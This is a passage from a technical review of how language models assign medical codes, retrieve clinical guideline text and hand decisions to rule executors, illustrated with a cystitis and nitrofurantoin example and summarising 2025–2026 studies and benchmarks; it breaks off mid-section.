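Masking one token at a time can reverse the model's preference between permitted codes. Suppose the model gives "N30" a probability of 0.3 and "N39" a probability of 0.2. After "N30", it gives only 10% of its probability to permitted endings, because it favours N30.2, a chronic form of cystitis that is not on the permitted list. After "N39", it gives 90% to ".0". Without a mask, it would write a permitted N30 code with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and N39.0 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, making N39.0 six times as likely. With the mask, it chooses N30 60% of the time, because each step compares only the next tokens. Beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel and compares them as they grow, reduces this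 problem.

One token can cover several characters, such as "30" or ".00", so at each point in the tree the software must work out which tokens fit, from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 262,000. Xu and Bouyarmane calculate these sets in advance with a standard algorithm for finding many strings at once. In their tests, preparing a list of 100,000 entries took 67 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a widely used general-purpose tool. Commercial services accept much shorter lists. Xu and Bouyarmane report that OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 permitted values and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120. A hospital that uses such a service has to narrow the list first, typically by retrieval, and if retrieval misses the right code, the model cannot output it.

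Xu and Bouyarmane also ran the method over all 74,719 entries in the 2026 release of ICD-10-CM. Every output was valid, but none was correct. Accuracy was also 0% without the constraint, when software instead matched the output to the most similar entry, so the constraint did not cause the failure. They attribute it to the model.

On shorter lists of non-medical labels, the effect of the constraint depended on the model. The small Qwen3-1.7B rarely wrote a valid label for customers' banking questions without the constraint, which raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 24.8%. Gemma 3 12B already wrote valid labels almost every time, and the constraint lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 83.0% on a list of 150 request types.

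A constraint does the most harm when the permitted set leaves out correct answers. The best evidence for this comes from programming. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, restricted models to programs that a checker accepted. When the checker accepted every valid program, the models wrote more working programs than they did without it. When it wrongly rejected some valid programs, it forced the models into text they would otherwise rarely write, and the number of working programs fell by up to 97%. Lists of medical codes are simpler than programming languages, so the loss may be smaller. But a clinic that permits only its 500 most common diagnoses creates the same kind of gap, because the model has to assign one of those 500 even to a patient who has a different condition.

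*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) compared constraints with retrieval on another programming task, writing requests to web services. Constraints eliminated illegal requests, while retrieval only reduced them. Constraints also made more of the requests correct, though many legal requests were still wrong. When the prompt already named the right service, retrieval slightly lowered accuracy because the models added unnecessary optional settings from the retrieved text. A list of candidate diagnoses might similarly lead a model to code conditions that the note barely supports.

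Researchers have trained a fairly small LLaMA model on death certificates and restricted its output to valid ICD-10 codes, according to *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), a paper on customs codes.

### Training on codes and on new code tokens

Restricting a model to valid codes does not ensure that it chooses the right one, so some researchers train it on coded notes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 70B on artificial notes raised its F1 score for exact ICD-10-CM codes from 18% to 70%. The test notes were also artificial, so real notes may well be harder to code.

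The form of the training examples strongly affects performance. Yuan and colleagues trained Claude 3 Haiku on only 67 notes. F1 rose from 41% to 57% when the examples paired each code with its description, but fell from 33% to zero when they contained codes alone. A model probably learns little from a string such as "N30.00" without the description "acute cystitis without hematuria".

In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the code strings. They collect each code's official description, synonyms and place in the classification, and convert this profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program divides all the codes into at most 128 groups with similar meanings, then divides each group again, and then once more. The three group numbers form the code's "semantic ID", with an extra token if two codes get the same three numbers. Acute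 systolic heart failure (I50.21) becomes 40-109-0, acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) becomes 40-109-1, and chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) becomes 40-110-0. The two acute conditions share their first two numbers, whereas ICD-10-CM groups acute systolic failure with chronic systolic failure.

Cheng and colleagues add a new token to the model's vocabulary for each group number at each level. They train the model to turn notes into semantic IDs. To give the new tokens meaning, they also train it to turn code profiles into IDs and IDs into code profiles. After training, constrained decoding limits the model's output to complete, existing IDs, and a table converts these back into ICD codes.

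The researchers tested four small models on two sets of hospital notes. Compared with training on ordinary codes, semantic IDs raised F1 by 1.3 to 8.0 points, and the highest score was 59.5%. Both versions could write only valid codes, so the gain came entirely from choosing better among them. In one model, F1 rose from 53.4% to 56.4%, but reached only 53.7% when the researchers shuffled the IDs among the codes. The improvement therefore depends on giving related codes related IDs.

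Accuracy remains low for rare diagnoses. In one of the two datasets, about 11,000 of the 16,000 codes appeared no more than ten times in the training notes. F1 on these codes rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, while F1 on codes that appeared more than 500 times was 63%. Early mistakes are also hard to undo, because the constraint keeps the model in the first group it chooses, even if that group is wrong. The IDs also stay fixed after training, so when ICD-10-CM adds a code in October, developers must give it an ID the model hasn't learned to use, whereas a lookup table needs only the new file.

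### Drug names and free text

A prefix tree can hold names as well as codes. One built from drug names would stop a model from inventing a drug, but the model could still choose the wrong one, since the tree would permit both "furantoin" (an antibiotic) and "glycerin" (a heart medicine) after "nitro". There is little evidence on drugs. Born and colleagues left medicines out of their reference labels, but when GPT-5.2 had to find phrases by position, the familiar drug name "ciprofloxacin" was among the phrases for which it most often invented a code.

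Drug names also vary in how specific they are. RxNorm has one entry for nitrofurantoin as an ingredient and others for particular strengths and forms. If the doctor dictated only "nitrofurantoin", the ingredient entry is the correct match. A model that selects the 100 mg modified-release capsule has added a strength and form that the doctor didn't state, even though the entry is real and the hospital may well stock the product.

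In a clinical note, these constraints normally cover only the fields for codes and names, because the surrounding prose has to stay free. A model can therefore enter N30.00 in the diagnosis field and write "kidney infection" in the next sentence. Software can reduce such mismatches by printing the official description from the release next to the code, so the doctor sees what it means. It can also have the model write its own description and compare the two, which would catch the errors Yuan and colleagues found, where a correct description appeared beside a wrong code. Text that must stay exactly as the doctor wrote it should not pass through the model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, several models summarised or edited a note they were supposed to copy word for word, and the paper suggests having ordinary software insert it.

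### When no code fits

Every closed list of codes has gaps. ICD-10-CM has residual categories, such as "other cystitis", which keep the data valid but lose detail. SNOMED CT has more concepts but still has gaps. In the study by Born and colleagues, one discharge summary described a patient as "oriented x1", meaning aware of only one thing, such as her own name. The labelling software attached the concept "Oriented to person, time and place", a valid and closely related code that describes a fully aware patient. A second model, used as a filter, caught the error.

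Constrained decoding forces a model to choose a code even when none fits, unless the permitted set includes "none of these". Models seldom choose that option even when they have it. In the ICPC-2 study, de Almeida and colleagues found that most models chose a code when the search had returned nothing suitable, even though the prompt expressly allowed an empty answer. They suggest training models on examples in which the correct answer is no code.

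Even a correct code can reverse the meaning of a note if the record stores nothing else. In the SNOMED CT dataset, the phrase "no vomiting" is correctly linked to the concept "Vomiting", and the word "no" remains in the text. For the cystitis patient, "no flank pain" would be linked to the code for flank pain, a typical sign of a kidney infection. The record therefore needs a separate field to mark the symptom as absent, and it should keep the doctor's original phrase beside the code so that readers can compare them.

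## Supplying guideline text when the model answers

Retrieval supplies a language model with guideline text when it answers. Ordinary software searches a collection of documents, puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. A developer can then update a guideline by replacing a file, without retraining the model. But the collection has to contain the right guideline, and the software has to keep each recommendation with its exceptions and rank the relevant passage high enough to include it in the prompt. The model then has to use the passage correctly.

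*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step a system of this kind for NICE's guidelines.

### Choosing the documents

Lewis and colleagues downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE on 16 July 2025 and kept the 300 that give general guidance. They left out funding appraisals of single drugs, which a search could easily return as treatment advice. But a narrow collection has gaps. NICE's antibiotic table refers prescribers to the British National Formulary, the national drug reference, for advice on particular groups of patients. If the cystitis patient once had jaundice from nitrofurantoin, a search of NICE guidelines alone is unlikely to find a passage that rules the drug out.

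Letting the model search the open web fills that gap but brings in unvetted documents. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), researchers asked two models with web search to predict the revision of a German lymphoma guideline. The models presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, and about a fifth of their citations were news reports. Official guidelines also contain errors, which a retrieval system would repeat with an accurate citation. The researchers had models proofread 28 German cancer guidelines and confirmed errors that included invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions.

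Copyright also limits the collection. Google built its disease management system, AMIE, in partnership with NICE, BMJ and the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, which supplied guideline and drug content. A hospital or start-up may not get similar access. NCCN's end-user agreement, for example, bars readers from using its cancer guidelines with AI tools.

A system without permission to use the leading guideline retrieves the closest document it has, perhaps another society's guideline or a free older edition. Because the citation is genuine, users cannot easily tell that the leading guideline is missing. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a dated list of the guidelines in the collection and naming the important ones they had to leave out.

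### Splitting guidelines into passages

The NICE guidelines in the collection average 9,611 words, and a document that covers many topics matches many questions weakly. Lewis and colleagues therefore converted each guideline to a simple text format that keeps headings, lists and tables, then split it at its main headings. They split pieces longer than 600 tokens again at subheadings or paragraph breaks, with a 50-token overlap between neighbouring pieces, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages, about 34 per guideline.

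Splitting at headings keeps most recommendations whole, but a condition may be some distance from the advice it limits. NICE's table gives the minimum eGFR of 45 beside nitrofurantoin, but the warning about patients between 30 and 44 is in a note below. Overlapping the passages by 50 tokens helps only if the split is nearby. A row separated from its heading is also dangerous, because NICE has similar tables for men and for pregnant women, who take the drug for seven days instead of three. One remedy is to store the guideline's title, the patient group and any notes with every passage.

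Layout can carry meaning that plain text loses. One recommendation in NICE's thyroid guideline lists adults with a suspected pituitary problem, then children and young people. The sentence after the list, about a further blood test, applies to both groups, but the model that Lewis and colleagues used as a judge applied it only to the second. They trace the error to the indentation. Flowcharts are harder still, because a program that extracts only the words in the boxes gives the model conditions and treatments without the arrows that link them.

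Lewis and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a customised retrieval system raised accuracy on questions about a hepatitis C guideline from 43% to 99%. The developers also rewrote the guideline's tables as plain text and tuned the prompt, so search alone does not explain the gain. Preparing 300 guidelines by hand would be much harder than preparing one.

### Searching and ranking

The NICE system runs two searches. The first, a standard keyword method called BM25, looks for the question's words in each passage and gives more weight to rare words. The second uses an embedding model, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the question is about a "water infection", BM25 misses a passage that mentions only cystitis. The embedding search finds it, but may rate tables for men and for women as equally relevant.

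To combine the two rankings, the software gives each passage a score:

score = Σ w_m / (k + rank_m)

Here rank_m is the passage's place in search m, w_m is the weight of that search, and k is a constant that limits the advantage of the top places. With weights of 1 and k = 60, a passage that ranks first by keywords and fourth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320. A passage that ranks second in both scores 2/62 = 0.0323, so it places higher. A slower model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each of the top 15 passages and reorders them.

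Lewis and colleagues tested the search on 7,901 questions, each of which GPT-4.1-Nano had written from one passage.

| Search method | Right passage came first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Meaning (Voyage-3-Large) | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Doctors' own questions would probably produce lower figures. The model wrote each test question with access to the answer, so its wording tends to match the passage. The search usually failed because a question was vague, and busy clinicians often ask vague questions. Each test question also needed only one passage, while a real question may need several. A doctor who types in the cystitis patient's symptoms may not mention her kidneys, so the search is unlikely to return a passage about kidney function.

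Similarity also doesn't show whether an edition is current, since an old recommendation and its replacement may differ by a single number. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models tend to follow outdated text in the prompt, so the software has to filter documents by date and status before it searches.

### Answering and checking the citations

The models then received the top ten passages for each of 70 hand-prepared questions, with instructions to use nothing else. To check the answers, the judge model measured faithfulness:

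faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% from memory and 99.5% with retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% when it could search NICE's website and 99.1% with the prepared passages. The scores from memory probably understate the models' accuracy, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the guideline text does not contain it.

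Seven NHS clinicians graded the retrieval system's answers to the same questions. They scored GPT-4.1 at 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini at 96.6%, but on average each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers as unsafe, and three of o4-mini's. Most of the unsafe answers omitted something, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The clinicians did not grade any answers written without retrieval, so their scores do not show how much retrieval improved safety. Lewis and colleagues also conclude that models without extended reasoning follow the supplied text better and should have priority in health care, but a comparison of two models on 70 questions is weak evidence for that.

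Faithfulness cannot detect omissions because it measures only whether the retrieved passage supports the claims in the answer. Suppose the passage has four elements: nitrofurantoin, the dose, a duration of three days, and an eGFR of at least 45. An answer that gives only the first three scores 3/3 for faithfulness, even though it covers 3/4 of the passage and omits the eGFR requirement that protects the patient.

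Software can confirm that the cited passage was among those retrieved, which rules out invented sources. A model or a person then has to judge whether the passage supports the claim for this patient group, and as strongly as the answer states it. A proper citation check should also include whether the answer has dropped any conditions in the passage.

Lewis and colleagues describe a stricter design that University College London Hospitals tried. The chatbot could only select and display exact passages from the hospital's guidelines, so it could not reword "consider" as "offer". It found all the critical information in a test on six short documents. The doctor still has to work out how the passages apply.

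### Whole guidelines in the prompt

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold several complete guidelines, so the guidelines don't have to be split up. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* describes a system, AMIE, that works this way. One part of AMIE talks to the patient and another plans the care. The planning part writes up to five search queries and compares them with the title and a short summary of each of 627 documents. It then loads whole documents, up to 256,000 tokens or about six guidelines on average. The model writes four draft plans and merges them into one with citations, which constrained decoding limits to a permitted set.

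In the trial against primary care physicians, specialists judged that AMIE's treatments followed the guidelines in 89% of cases at the first visit and 93% at the third, compared with 75% and 81% for the physicians. AMIE's treatment plans were also more often precise enough to act on (94% against 67% at the first visit). The physicians practised in Canada and India, while the reference plans followed NICE and BMJ guidance, so the physicians' lower scores may partly reflect differences in local practice.

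Saab, Stutz and colleagues published the study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, in *Nature* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, supplementary experiments compared AMIE's set-up with the underlying models alone. The set-up greatly improved results with the old Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its advantage almost vanished with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models may need less help organising their reasoning, but they still need the current guideline text.

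Longer prompts cost more to process. Ten NICE passages come to about 6,000 tokens, so AMIE's guideline text would cost roughly 40 times as much at the same price per token. Lewis and colleagues put their system's cost at about 1.5 cents a question and its response time at 5 to 10 seconds, while Google allowed AMIE's planning step up to a minute.

A long prompt can include an exception that appears a page after the recommendation, and it lets the model compare guidelines for a patient with several conditions. Relevant text can still be left out. AMIE has to choose about six of 627 documents, and if it doesn't choose the right one, the whole guideline is missing from the prompt. Text that is in the prompt may also have no effect on the answer.

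Short passages are easier to audit than whole guidelines. A screen can show ten of them beside the answer, and a doctor can read the relevant one in seconds. AMIE's published sample plan cites whole documents, which are typically 30 to 50 pages long. A sensible compromise is to give the model the full guideline but require it to quote the exact sentence behind each recommendation, so that software can search for the quote in the document.

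### Why the right passage is not enough

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new edition, so the models did not have to search for it. A judge model then scored whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included all the revised advice.

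| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even the best model gave clinically wrong answers about 8% of the time with the correct text in its prompt. Common faults in Qwen3-4B's answers included missing qualifiers, the wrong strength of recommendation and the wrong patient group. When a guideline revision changed the strength of the advice or the group it covered, about one answer in ten kept outdated content. Telling the model to put the new text first cut the share of all answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed the share that included the whole revision.

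Including everything is a demanding standard, and some of the omissions were minor. But two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, a sample weighted towards likely failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

Making a decision also takes more steps than restating a recommendation. For the cystitis patient, the model has to find her eGFR in the record, compare it with the limit and look for anything that overrides the table. The models that Chen and colleagues tested often reached the wrong conclusion even with the entire guideline in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems on real laboratory reports, Baichuan-M4 scored highest at stating the applicable rule and its source, with 34% of the points, but lowest at recommending what to do next, with 8%.

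Physicians also get many questions wrong when they have the relevant text. One test of AMIE used 600 multiple-choice questions based on American and British drug information. On the harder questions, physicians answered 42% correctly without the relevant drug label and 48% with it in front of them. AMIE, which had to find the label itself, improved from 51% without it to 58%.

### When nothing relevant turns up

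A search always returns its closest matches, even when none of them answers the question. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested how such near matches affect accuracy. They retried questions that models had previously answered wrongly, adding different summaries of medical research to the prompt. Accuracy was 79% with the summary that contained the answer, 23% with the three most similar summaries from the PubMed database, excluding the right one, and 10% with random summaries. Closely related text therefore helped a little, but the models still got about three in four questions wrong and could now cite published research for their wrong answers.

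If the model abstains, users can see that it has no answer, instead of getting an error they may not notice. The NICE system's prompt told the model to say it had found no relevant NICE guidelines if the passages did not help. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the model followed this instruction, and other evidence suggests that models often do not say when they lack an answer. Without any supplied text in the prompt, GPT-5 recognised only 37% of the questions for which Wang and Chen's sources reported too little evidence to answer.

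Developers should not rely on the prompt alone to make the system abstain when it lacks a relevant guideline. They can also set a minimum relevance score, so that the software withholds passages that score below it and reports that it found nothing. If the minimum is too high, the system refuses questions it could have answered, and doctors stop using it. To test the system fairly, developers can remove a guideline from the collection, ask questions which that guideline answered, and count how often the system abstains.

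When the system refuses to answer, it should say that no guideline in its collection covers the question. Saying that no guideline exists may be false, especially if a publisher withheld permission to include one. The system can also answer part of a question and abstain on the rest. For the cystitis patient, it could give NICE's first-choice drug and the kidney function limit on its use, then add that it found nothing about earlier reactions to the drug.

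### Clinical search products

Doctors already use commercial systems that search medical sources and answer with citations. The best known is OpenEvidence, which receives more than a million questions a day from American physicians. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on structured questions based on guidelines, but that its accuracy varied in complex cases.

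Two larger comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results on whether such products beat general models. In a *Nature Medicine* study, advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outperformed both OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI on medical questions, as AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors. According to JMIR (2026), it also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing tool. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the AMIE study who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, acknowledged its limitations but called it "in line with a lot of the evaluation literature".

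Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 American physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions from doctors. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on every measure. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on source quality.

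The questions are more realistic than examination questions, but they came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. The result on sources deserves particular caution because physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and typically spent about two minutes on each comparison. They were judging whether an answer sounded well sourced, and could not open a reference to check that it applied to the right group of patients.

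Zhao and colleagues' test is narrower but closer to guideline use, because its expected answers are based on source passages. On the laboratory reports, OpenEvidence scored highest of the ten systems at applying a rule to the patient, with 70% of the points, nearly twice the average. GPT-5.6-sol, a general model, scored highest at recommending what to do next, but with only 25%.

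## Running guidelines as explicit rules

A language model can have the right guideline in its prompt and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One remedy is to give that step to a rule executor, ordinary software that applies a guideline's conditions to structured patient data and always gives the same result for the same input. The nitrofurantoin decision for the cystitis patient is simple enough to write this way. The software works down the list and stops at the first line that applies:

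1. She is pregnant or has signs of a kidney infection: leave this list and use the guidance for that condition.
2. She has had a serious reaction to nitrofurantoin: rule the drug out.
3. Her record contains no eGFR: ask the doctor.
4. Her eGFR is 45 or more: permit nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release twice a day for three days.
5. Her eGFR is at least 30 but below 45: permit it only with caution, against bacteria that resist or probably resist several drugs.
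6. Her eGFR is below 30: rule the drug out.

Even this short list adds to NICE's table. The table has entries for 45 or more and for 30 to 44, so a result of 44.6 fits neither, and line 5 has to cover it. Line 2 is general medical knowledge, and line 6 comes from the EAU. Line 3 prompts the doctor instead of blocking the drug, because not every patient needs a kidney test.

### Translation by hand

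Researchers have tried to turn medical guidance into software since the early 1980s, when they built the systems ONCOCIN and HELP, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues*. Many specialised languages followed, and Arden Syntax was one of the earliest. Each Arden Syntax module holds the logic for a single decision. It specifies when the rule becomes relevant, which conditions activate it and what the system then does.

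PROforma and similar languages describe whole plans, in which decisions and actions happen in sequence or in parallel, as *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains. A PROforma plan could include a back-up prescription that the patient uses only if she is no better after 48 hours.

Arden modules were hard to share because each one defined its patient data locally. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* calls this the "curly braces problem", after the brackets that enclosed those definitions. A second hospital could copy the kidney limit but had to rewrite the part that finds the eGFR in its own database. Clinical Quality Language (CQL), the current standard, works with shared formats for patient data, such as FHIR. Authors write CQL as readable text, which a compiler turns into a form that software can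 run. American quality programmes use it widely.

None of these languages removed the work of translating guidelines into rules, which Xie and Du still describe as a bottleneck. The work takes clinicians, software engineers and specialists in representing knowledge, according to *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*. For *A Computer-Interpretable Guideline for COVID-19*, one specialist spent four days colour-coding a guideline's sentences: blue for diagnosis or treatment, black for sentences unsuitable as rules, and red for vague ones that needed a doctor's explanation. Labelling the medical terms took two more days before the team could start on the rules.

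NICE had a similar experience in 2022–23. With partners from industry, universities and the health service, it converted only the drug treatment section of its type 2 diabetes guideline, one of about 300 NICE guidelines. According to *2023 MCBK global meeting*, this took two in-person workshops with fortnightly calls in between, and the group still had to show afterwards that the result was useful in practice.

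### Translation by language model

Language models can now write the first draft of the rules. Researchers have used very different methods to check how faithfully these drafts follow the guidelines, and some published scores do not measure this.

In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model turn guidelines on headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer into decision trees. Some points in a tree check for one feature, such as a sudden "thunderclap" headache. Others count features, as in the criteria for migraine, which require at least two out of three. The researchers compared each tree with its guideline and found that the model sometimes got the required number wrong. It also handled time limits, such as a symptom lasting more than a certain number of weeks, less precisely than the symptoms themselves. They fixed these faults by changing the prompt, regenerating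 the tree and making some edits by hand, but do not report how many they found.

The test scores come from a later stage, in which software follows the corrected decision tree and prompts GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question about the patient at each point. Another model generated the 323 test patient cases from the same trees, so a mistake left in a tree would not lower the score.

The system referred every patient who needed a referral, but all 99 back-pain patients needed one, so referring everyone would also have scored 100% on that group. For headache, the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system also referred roughly 21 of the 30 patients who did not need it. It did worse at choosing the right pathway, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. Phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" often caused errors. Since the trees check for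 the most urgent conditions first, one wrong "yes" near the top sends the patient to a specialist before the software reaches the right branch.

Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026) directly measured how faithfully a program could turn the NCCN's prostate cancer guideline into a graph in *Guideline2Graph*. Their program splits the document into sections with fixed boundaries, has a model build a graph for each section, then merges the graphs and removes duplicates. Human reviewers prepared a reference graph with 32 points (clinical states, decisions or recommendations) and 56 labelled arrows between them. The program found 30 of the points and 49 of the arrows. An older general-purpose method, running on the same model, found nine of the arrows.

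However, 22 of the 71 arrows in the program's graph matched nothing in the reference. A reviewer who reads the guideline alongside the graph may well notice a missing arrow, but an extra one looks legitimate. An executor will follow it to whatever treatment it leads to. The test also covers only one guideline.

The most thorough check of individual rules comes from Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE's guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into a logic program. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, then defines relations such as "offer" and "have", and finally writes the rules. One of their examples is:

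offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("pancreatic abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the rule offers this scan to a patient who has pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. Three clinicians who had been introduced to the notation compared each rule with NICE's sentence and with a plain-English version of the rule. On average, they rated 54.8% of the lung cancer translations fully correct. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent", and invented content was rare. The model also did not capture the order of steps in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct", because it never treated the drainage as a separate step.

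The pancreatic rules scored higher, but all six worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic guidance, so the lung score is a better indication of how the method would perform on a new guideline. Careful preparation may also matter less than the researchers expected. A simpler prompt that went straight to the rules scored 58.2% on lung cancer, and the difference between the two lung scores could easily be due to chance.

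People also make errors when translating guidelines into rules. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" who have weight loss and one of several other symptoms. In the researchers' own worked example, the age condition is X>60, which excludes everyone who is exactly 60. The rule they print from the model's output has the correct limit.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions. By their per-patient figures, the program produced 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have, plus seven it should not have. They attribute most of these errors to patient facts that the model missed or added when it read the descriptions. Seven of the 18 omissions were the same recommendation, which the program produced for none of the seven patients it applied to. A failure this consistent is at least easy to notice and investigate, because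 anyone can look up which condition the program did not find.

### MedDEx

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe MedDEx, a system in which the model reads the record and writes the answer but software makes the decision in between. Each guideline becomes a "rule pack":

B = (P, F, G)

P is the list of conditions to look up in the record, F contains formulas for values that the software has to calculate, and G is the decision graph. For a patient record x, MedDEx then takes four steps:

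(ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)

s = ŝ ∪ F(e)

O = R_B(s)

y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O)

The language model, M, first reads the record and fills in ŝ, a set of fixed fields, each with a limited list of possible values. It also copies out e, the raw evidence for any calculation. The software applies the formulas to e and adds the results to ŝ, which gives the full patient state, s. The rule executor, R_B, starts at the top of the graph and takes one branch at a time until it reaches an endpoint, where the guideline permits a set of options, O. Finally, the model writes the answer, y, from the record, s and G_O, the guideline text for those options.

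For the cystitis patient, the model would fill in "pregnant: no", "past reaction: no" and "eGFR: 52". The executor would stop at line 4 of the list, and the model would write the prescription. If her record gave only her blood creatinine, F would contain the formula that converts it to an eGFR. When an endpoint permits several options, the model chooses among them.

Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with other methods on MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice test based on cancer decision trees, and on MEGA-CDP, which scores both the conclusion and the steps. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. MedAgents has several copies of the model play different specialists and discuss the case, and MA-RAG retrieves more text when its draft answers disagree.

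| Method | MedGUIDE accuracy | Model calls per MedGUIDE case | MEGA-CDP, agreement with conclusion | MEGA-CDP, similarity of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.8% | 1.0 | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Guideline retrieval | 51.7% | 1.0 | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| MedAgents | 69.4% | 20.7 | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| MA-RAG | 69.3% | 1.1 | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| MedDEx | 69.7% | 2.0 | 96.3% | 80.7% |

The 13-point gain on MEGA-CDP is large, and the gain with Llama 3.1 8B was larger, from 74.3% to 92.2%. But Lu and colleagues compiled their rules from the decision trees released with the benchmark, and the test patients and correct answers come from the same trees. MedDEx therefore ran the same logic that defined the correct answers. The other methods received the same guideline content, so the result is good evidence that software follows a given tree more reliably than a small model does. It doesn't show that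 96% of the recommendations matched the original guidelines, because if a tree misstated its guideline, a recommendation that repeated the error would be scored as correct.

The scores also use a different scale from the original benchmark results. Chen and colleagues reported 60.9% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the same cases, so MedDEx's 96.3% is not comparable with the 75.4% they reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

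On MedGUIDE, MedDEx scored less than one point higher than the model alone. Lu and colleagues explain that several answer options may remain after the rules have run, which leaves the choice to the model. They emphasize speed instead. MedDEx called the model twice and finished a case in about a second, while MedAgents called it about 21 times and took roughly two and a half minutes. This difference is a fair argument against elaborate discussions between models but a weaker one for rules, because the model alone reached almost the same accuracy with one call in 0.9 seconds.

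Retrieval lowered MedGUIDE accuracy by 17 points, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why. Models do better on MedGUIDE when the prompt includes the correct decision tree, so retrieval may often have returned the wrong passages or only part of its logic.

A third test used 1,000 real lung cancer records, each with the plan that the patient's own clinician wrote. Nine treatment scenarios cover these patients, and Lu and colleagues tried several ways of getting a model to choose the right one. They supplied the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage each time, and counted how often the choice agreed with the clinician's plan:

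| How the scenario was chosen | Agreement with the clinician's plan |
|---|---|
| Model, with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, with the guideline's entry rules as well | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| The same, with constrained decoding and no reasoning | 12.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% |

Showing the model the rules helped a great deal, but no later change did. Constrained decoding guaranteed a valid scenario but produced the worst choices. The executor's advantage came mostly from patients whose cancer had spread, where the order of the checks matters more. For the other patients, the executor agreed with clinicians 73.5% of the time, against 69.4% for the model with only the list. Some of the executor's remaining disagreements may not be errors, since a clinician may have had good reason to depart from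 the guideline.

The three models Lu and colleagues tested are small, with seven or eight billion parameters each. Larger models would probably choose scenarios better, which would shrink the benefit of an executor. The benefit might not disappear, though, because much larger models also made many errors on MEGA-CDP.

### Exact rules, wrong facts

Suppose the model reads the cystitis patient's record and enters an eGFR of 52. The executor moves past the first three lines, stops at line 4 and correctly permits nitrofurantoin.

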